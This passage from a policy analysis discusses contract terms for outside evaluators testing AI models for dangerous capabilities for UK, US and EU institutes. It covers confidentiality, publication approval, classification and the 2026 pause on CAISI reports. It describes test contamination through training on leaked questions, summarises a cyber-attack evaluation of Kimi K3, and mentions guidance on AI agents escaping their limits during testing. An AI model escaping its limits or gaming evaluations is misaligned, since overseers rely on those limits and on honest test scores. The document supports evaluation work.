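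The tender notice doesn't define "private". The word could cover only the questions and answers, which would let a contractor publish its method or the scores of models it tested, or it could rule out even a description of what the test measures. The notice also lists a reference procedure and a reporting template but doesn't call either private. Contractors have good reason to press for publication of both, because other evaluators could use them and developers could see how the AI Office intends to judge their models.

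Adapted tests are harder to classify as new or existing work. If SecureBio rewrites a tenth of the questions in an existing test to match the Commission's risk scenarios, it could argue that only that tenth is new. The Commission could reply that the selection and scoring are new too. SecureBio should settle this in writing for each test, since it may want to use the rest of the questions for CAISI or its own research.

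A legal dispute may force the AI Office to disclose secret test questions. A developer facing a restriction would probably demand to see the questions its model failed, and after that the AI Office couldn't safely reuse them on that developer's models. The AI Office will need spare questions, or a way for the two sides' experts to examine the failed questions under strict conditions.

### Confidentiality

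Confidentiality clauses, such as clause 15 of the UK core terms and Article II.8 of the Commission's model contract, cover what each side learns from the other. Evaluators should ask for a list of what counts as confidential and an exception for general methods and skills. Without that exception, a researcher who learned a better way to prompt models while working on an AISI contract might hesitate to use it elsewhere.

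DSIT has to answer freedom of information requests, so confidentiality terms need to protect the evaluator's information too. On an RM6200 contract, an evaluator can list its test questions in Joint Schedule 4, which covers commercially sensitive information. DSIT still decides what to release, but the list makes it less likely that an official will release the questions by mistake.

It's also worth agreeing who the evaluator may warn in an emergency. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale gives reliable help with a nerve agent, and its contact at the institute doesn't reply for a week. A strict clause might bar the evaluator from telling the developer. The evaluator can ask for a named second contact in the government, and for permission to alert the developer if neither contact responds within a few days.

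### Approval before publication

RM6200's publicity rule, which is also in clause 15, might not apply to a scientific paper that doesn't mention the contract. But if the buyer owns the test and the data, the evaluator still needs permission to use them.

An approval clause with no deadline can do as much damage as a ban. If officials take six months to clear a paper about current models, the models may be out of date when it appears. The evaluator should ask for:

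- a fixed review period, such as 30 days, after which silence counts as consent
- a closed list of reasons for objecting, such as hazardous detail or a developer's confidential information
- objections in writing that identify the passages to change
- a limit on any delay, such as 90 days.

Buyers will reasonably resist automatic consent for work on weapons. A compromise is to let silence count as consent to publish methods and summary scores, but not questions or model answers. The evaluator should also make sure that the buyer can't object because a result is embarrassing. This is much easier to agree on before anyone knows the results.

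### Using the client's name

An evaluator that can't name its client can't disclose who paid for its work. Scientific journals normally require authors to disclose their funding, and outsiders need this information to judge an evaluator's independence. The contract should include an agreed sentence naming the client and the contract, which the evaluator can use in papers and on its website. Ideally, it should also let the evaluator publish the price.

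The client may want protection in return. Under the Commission's model contract, a contractor that uses the results must make clear that the opinions are its own. An evaluator should welcome such a disclaimer because it also makes it easier to publish findings the client dislikes.

### Security classification

In Britain, AISI's suppliers may have to handle OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material, which they can't freely publish. The risk of restrictions on publishing is higher in the United States. CAISI's remit is to lead "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST, but Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a separate classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order puts the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of that process (Budd, 2026). The NSA's director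 decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They normally could not classify a test that an evaluator wrote with donors' money, but they could classify one written under a government contract. An evaluator working on cyber or biological risks should therefore keep separate files and staff records for the two kinds of work. It should also ask whether officials can classify the work after it has started, and who would then pay for secure storage and staff with security clearances.

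### Terms that outlast the contract

Confidentiality and ownership clauses usually still apply after the final payment. Under the Commission's model contract, the confidentiality duty can last as long as the information stays confidential, possibly forever. An evaluator with five such contracts must track five sets of restrictions, some covering work by staff who have left.

The simplest request is an end date for the publication limits, such as three years after the contract. It also makes sense to tie the release of a test to its usefulness. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the test no longer separates strong models from weak ones, and the questions could be published unless they contain hazardous information. The evaluator could ask for the right to publish when the buyer retires the test or hasn't used it for a year.

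### Reasons for secrecy, and its costs

Leaking part of a test can distort its scores. Suppose a model gets 50% of 600 questions right, about the typical score Scale reported on DualChem. If a developer trains the model on 200 of the questions and it learns the answers, it will get those 200 right and half of the other 400, a score of 67%. A typical model would then match the best models' score on DualChem.

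NIST has the same worry about its own tests. In 2026 it started a programme for testing models on data that their makers haven't seen, beginning with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Outside researchers can have their models scored without seeing the questions. An institute could offer a similar service for dangerous capabilities, though it would have to control who receives detailed results.

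Hazardous content is a stronger reason for secrecy because it can still do harm long after the test has stopped being useful. For example, a marking scheme for a question about culturing a virus may contain the correct procedure, which would help a malicious reader.

Neither reason justifies withholding everything. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described in detail tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also reported that the network had no active defenders, which is very important for judging the result. The report showed readers how dangerous the model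 was without giving them instructions for an attack.

The same assessment included ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Because the test is public, other researchers with access to the models can repeat that comparison. Outsiders can't rerun a private test or check the quality of its questions, and a wrong answer key can go unnoticed for years.

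Secrecy also harms the evaluator, because its researchers need publications to get their next jobs and the organisation needs evidence of past work to win its next contract. It can partly make up for this by asking to publish a few sample questions, to have a second evaluator bound by the same secrecy rules check the test, and to have its staff named as authors on any government report that uses their work.

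### Limits set by the developer

An evaluator that used a model under a developer's terms needs more than the government's permission to publish. Those terms often forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards. For unreleased models, the developer will usually want to approve anything published about the results. In the Kimi K3 study, the British and American institutes tested US models with some safeguards switched off, which needs the developers' cooperation. The text gives only an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and doesn't name them. The institutes didn't explain why, so it isn't clear whether the developers or the governments wanted the results reported this way.

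Developers can also limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

A developer can also make government findings public. According to Transformer, the 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, the reports they publish with new models, listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found but none from CAISI. An evaluator whose work for AISI exposes a flaw could ask the developer for a named credit in the system card.

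| Restriction | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
| The government owns the test | The government |
| A developer's confidential information | The developer |
| Results from an unreleased model | Usually the developer, and the government if it arranged the access |
| Classified information | The government |
| Terms of service on a public model | The developer |

Before signing, an evaluator should ask the institute which publication rules in its agreement with the developer will apply to contractors. The evaluator should also record what kind of access it used for each result. If it runs the same test on publicly available models through its own accounts, it has a better chance of publishing at least those scores, provided the contract and the terms of service allow it.

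### The halt in CAISI's reports

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the new executive order into effect. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The White House gave no public reason, and a spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

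On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models through its public reports on DeepSeek.

CAISI published again three weeks later, on 17 July, when it released the 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In the summary, CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the two institutes updated it on 12 August. There is no evidence that Budd's letter caused the change. The halt may never have applied to Chinese models, or officials may have relaxed it.

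On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had been blocked from publishing reports. Khanna (2026) also cited press coverage that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study both in its AI Action Plan. The published summaries support that claim. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The GLM-5.2 summary has no comparable finding. Khanna wanted answers by 1 September, and it is unclear whether he got any.

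CAISI still publishes methods, but there's no sign of a new model assessment since the summer. By 8 November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their limits during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November, NIST opened a draft guide to uplift studies for public comment until 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

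The halt also changed less for American models than the headlines suggested. NIST's earlier list of the centre's output includes two pre-release model tests that CAISI, then under its original name, ran with its British counterpart (NIST). The later model assessments on that list are of DeepSeek's models. CAISI had therefore already stopped publishing separate reports on unreleased American models, probably because its agreements keep those results confidential.

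### Whether the halt bound outside evaluators

The reports describe an instruction to CAISI and don't mention its contractors or partners. The best evidence that outside partners could still publish is DualChem, which Scale released during the halt while keeping the questions private. Fenkell told FedScoop that he couldn't share details of Scale's other work with the centre, so even a partner free to publish one test may be unable to discuss others.

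DualChem is weaker evidence about paid contractors, because Scale was working under a CRADA, had evaluated the models itself and was publishing its own results. A contractor such as SecureBio might need written permission from NIST, depending on the clauses in its order. If officials told NIST not to give permission, the halt would bind the contractor too, even if no one sent it an instruction. A contractor with the ordinary right to publish under 52.227-14 would be in a much stronger position.

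The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An evaluator negotiating with NIST at that time couldn't check whether the framework restricted what evaluators could publish.

### What has come out

The table lists work by the two institutes and their partners that reached the public. Some of it involved no payment to an outsider.

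| Publication | Date | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models | 30 September 2025 | Universities and other agencies helped build the private tests |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Not clear |
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Not clear |
| AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Carnegie Mellon wrote one of the tests |
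| Practices for handling AI incidents | October 2026 | Members of NIST's consortium commented on it |
| DualChem | 28 October 2026 | Scale built the test, ran it and published the results |
| Draft guide to uplift studies | 24 November 2026 | Open to public comment |

CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation is a useful precedent for evaluators that build private tests. It used 19 tests, some public and some private, and CAISI published the results without releasing the private questions. An evaluator can ask for its own questions to be kept private in the same way, and for credit by name. NIST's announcement didn't name the universities that had helped.

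The work that governments buy from outside evaluators is largely missing from the public record. No public report is known to include results from Deloitte's chemistry and biology tests, Rethink Priorities' cyber and autonomy work or SecureBio's order from NIST. The buyers may have wanted held-out tests, the work may be unfinished, or AISI may have used it in reports without crediting the supplier. SecureBio's virology test and its study of beginners are public, but neither is known to come from a government contract. The Systemic grants should leave a clearer record, because their recipients had to try to publish.
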